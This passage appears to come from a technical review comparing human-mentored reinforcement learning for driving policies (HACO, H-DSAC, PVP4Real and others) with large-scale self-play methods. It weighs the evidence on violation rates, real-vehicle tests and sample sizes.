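| HACO (2022) | one per experiment | counted | violations per trip in simulation |
| HAIM-DRL (2024) | one | counted | violations per trip in simulation |
| H-DSAC (2025) | not reported | counted in simulation only | violations in simulation, examples on a real car |
| PVP4Real (2025) | not reported | not reported | success rates on real robots |
| Online behaviour cloning (2026) | not reported | not reported | a violation score in simulation |

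H-DSAC provides the best evidence that a mentor can make both training and the finished policy safer. Its MetaDrive experiment used 20 scenes for training and ten others for testing. With a mentor at a steering wheel, H-DSAC had 32 violations in 50,000 steps. DSAC, the same kind of algorithm trained with a reward and no human, had 7,440 in a million steps.

DSAC's total number of violations is 232 times as high as the mentored policy's, because DSAC trained for about 20 times as many steps and committed about 12 times as many violations per step. The mentor's protection therefore mattered much more here than in Li and colleagues' HACO study. One reason is that agents training without a mentor committed violations more often here, at 7.4 per 1,000 steps for DSAC and 7.9 for SAC, compared with 2.8 for the reward-shaped SAC in the HACO study.

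A person who drove alone for 50,000 steps had 23 violations, or 0.46 per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.64 for H-DSAC during training. The human mentor thus kept a car with an untrained policy almost as safe as one that a person drove throughout. PVP's rate was nearly the same as H-DSAC's, at 0.67, which suggests that the mentor provided most of the protection and the choice of algorithm contributed little.

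In the tests, H-DSAC had 0.31 violations per trip with a standard deviation of 0.03, and DSAC had 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.08. With three and five runs respectively, a standard significance test gives a $p$-value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the comparison used only one reward for DSAC, which deducted 5 points for a collision and added 10 for reaching the destination. The paper did not test a larger deduction or a Lagrangian method that adjusts it, either of which might have made DSAC's policy just as safe.

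The evidence from online behaviour cloning is more confusing. Researchers collected live keyboard corrections to three existing driving policies in CARLA and trained a smaller network on those corrections. The network predicts the human's action and the probability that a human would take over. The car follows a weighted average of the original policy's action and the network's predicted action, with more weight on the network's as the takeover probability rises. This differs from a takeover, where the human has full control, and it could produce the bad compromise between two swerves described earlier.

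*Learning from Human Driving* claims that the corrections both improved driving and reduced traffic violations. Its main results support this claim on short routes but not on long ones. In the table below, a higher violation score means fewer violations.

| Original policy, long routes | Route completed before | Route completed after | Violation score before | Violation score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
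| StructNav | 31.7% | 49.9% | 0.698 | 0.625 |
| LFG | 38.9% | 46.9% | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| LMDrive | 46.9% | 54.8% | 0.724 | 0.650 |

All three violation scores got worse, partly because the cars drove further and had more opportunities to break a rule. CARLA's usual score starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor below 1 for each violation. StructNav covered 57 per cent more of its route, so at a steady rate of violations its score should have fallen from 0.698 to about 0.57. It fell only to 0.625, so StructNav probably committed fewer violations per kilometre after the corrections. LFG scored 0.642, compared with 0.62 expected from the same calculation. LMDrive scored 0.650, compared with an expected 0.69, so it seems to have become less safe even after allowing for distance.

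On the shortest routes, all three scores improved, with LMDrive's rising from 0.787 to 0.920. On medium-length routes, the paper's main results give LMDrive a score of 0.745 before the corrections and 0.856 after them, but a later comparison gives the same uncorrected policy 0.845, which would reduce the improvement to 0.011. The corrections also came from routes in the benchmark that the team then used for testing, so the results may overstate how well the policies would do on new roads.

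The experiment included a small test of driving experience, in which policies that learned from experienced drivers scored only 2 to 3 per cent higher overall than those that learned from inexperienced ones. The paper explains that most of LMDrive's errors were obvious, such as a wrong turn, and took no great skill to correct. This explanation is sensible and fits the larger difference in PE-RLHF's tests, where amateurs had to correct a car that was still learning the basics.

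### What a simulated crash is worth

Huang and colleagues report training times of 42 hours for the reinforcement learning methods and 65 minutes for HAIM-DRL. If training takes place entirely in a simulator, many developers would choose two days of an unattended computer over an hour of an attentive driver. The thousands of simulated crashes during those two days are no reason to choose the driver, and ParkingWorld improved its policy by letting such collisions happen and learning from them.

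The mentor's protection matters when training moves to a real vehicle, but the violation rates in simulation would be far too high there. At ten steps a second, one violation per 1,000 steps means one every 100 seconds. H-DSAC's mentors did a little better, at one every 156 seconds. The rate on an ordinary road should be much lower, because MetaDrive scatters cones, warning triangles and other obstacles over its roads, and a violation may be only a knocked-over cone, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude lower before anyone could train a real car this way.

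*From Learning to Mastery* reports training a real car on the campus roads of Tianjin University. The policy began from scratch, so the car's first movements were close to random. The driver could override it with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. A laser scanner detected obstacles, and software converted the detections into 240 distance readings like those in MetaDrive. Training lasted 100,000 steps. The paper gives the duration as about two hours, but at ten steps a second it would be about 2.8 hours.

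The car then completed its training route, where it gave way to a crossing pedestrian. On a new route, it steered round an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. This is a real achievement for a policy with less than three hours of experience, but a few examples are limited evidence of safety. The paper does not give the number of test trips, a comparison with another method on the same roads, or a count of collisions or near misses during training. At the collision rate seen in simulation, there would have been about 64 collisions. The true number was presumably close to zero, and reporting it would have best shown what a live mentor can do.

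The paper also does not show whether the car needed to learn on the road. Because the car's input resembled MetaDrive's, the team could have trained a policy in the simulator, put it in the car and counted how often the driver had to take over. Training on the road would be worth the risk only if that policy did badly.

Peng and colleagues have a stronger case for training without a simulator, because their robots had to react to camera images and people, which are both hard to simulate well. They tested a four-legged robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot. Their method, PVP4Real, adds an imitation term to PVP, so the policy learns both to choose actions with high proxy values and to copy the mentor directly. Each robot trained for 2,000 steps at five steps a second, which took about seven minutes of supervision within a 15-minute session.

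In one task, a robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide without hitting boxes or people. The comparison policy was trained by behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving. PVP4Real's 2,000 steps included the robot's own driving, so the human had to drive less.

| Corridor test | Behavioural cloning, successes in 20 | PVP4Real, successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
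| Moving straight | 5 | 20 |
| Static obstacles | 10 | 17 |
| Moving person | 9 | 18 |
| Emergency stop | 12 | 20 |

In a second task, the robots had to follow a person from about four metres away. The four-legged robot trained with PVP4Real succeeded in every trial, including 20 in which the person set off sharply to one side, which nobody had done during training. The cloned policy failed all 20. Peng and colleagues think the human's corrections had taught the robot what to do when it was about to lose sight of the person, which rarely happens when a human does all the driving.

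These results show that takeovers can teach a real robot quickly. They are weaker evidence about crashes, because a trial also counted as a failure if the robot got stuck, and the cloned policy often did. The samples are also small for a safety claim. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, which may be acceptable for a delivery robot learning to stop in a corridor, but not for a car. In the paper's MetaDrive experiment, which had eight runs per method and a trained network that acted as the human expert, PVP4Real needed less help from the expert than PVP did.

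### Policies trained without human correction

While these methods reduced the amount of driving a policy needs, other researchers made simulated driving so fast that the amount hardly matters. They use self-play, in which one policy controls many of the cars in a scene and learns from their interactions. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known example, Gigaflow, on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Their simulator produces 42 years of driving experience per hour, or 35 years in the 50 minutes of a HACO session.

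Gigaflow's policy learned without any human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the same policy beat the best earlier results in CARLA, in the planning benchmark nuPlan and on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Most of those earlier results came from systems trained for one benchmark, often on its own data.

*TerraZero* (2026) trains a driving policy from random weights using only rewards. During training, the software varies how much each part of the reward counts and how the car handles, and it gives these settings to the policy as input. Changing the settings later can make the car drive differently without further training. To make a HACO policy drive more gently, a human mentor would have to teach it again.

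*DriveZero* (2026) compared training in which the policy controls only one car with self-play, in which it also controls up to ten surrounding vehicles. The four self-play variants averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 over six closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next, and none scored below 87.3 on any test. Training with one car worked about as well, and self-play had no consistent advantage. The method uses no human correction, but it does use some human data because the training traffic included recorded vehicles.

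These scores can't be compared with HACO's 0.79 violations per trip because the roads, traffic and scoring rules all differ. No study appears to have tested a policy trained by takeovers and one trained by large-scale self-play on the same roads. The closest comparison is with SAC, PPO and DSAC in MetaDrive, but it greatly understates what simulation can do, because a million steps at 40 km/h cover only about 1,100 km, less than a millionth of the distance driven in Gigaflow. Even with SAC trained so little, HACO only matched its safety in tests.

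Self-play also weakens Li and colleagues' argument that nobody can write a reward for everything a driver has to do. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that naturalistic driving can emerge without human demonstrations, because cars that share a road have to deal with each other. The designers still have to choose the rewards, but they don't need to describe each manoeuvre.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes how policies that have only met copies of themselves can learn conventions that work well among themselves but badly with people. For example, two such cars might always settle who goes first through a gap by a rule that no human driver would guess. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both this paper and the Gigaflow paper, so the criticism is a refinement from someone who believes in self-play. MetaDrive's tests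 wouldn't reveal this problem in any policy, because formulas drive the other vehicles.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving policies through self-play, with a simple reward for reaching the goal safely and an additional term that kept behaviour close to 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers they had not seen in training. The researchers say they used 2,500 times less human data than comparable imitation methods.

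The half hour of recorded driving is shorter than a single HACO session. Recording is also easier than taking over from the policy, since the driver doesn't have to wait for mistakes or react to them. Takeovers, however, address the errors this particular policy makes. An experiment could train one copy of the same self-play policy on 30 minutes of recordings and another with a live mentor for 30 minutes, then count each copy's collisions among human drivers.
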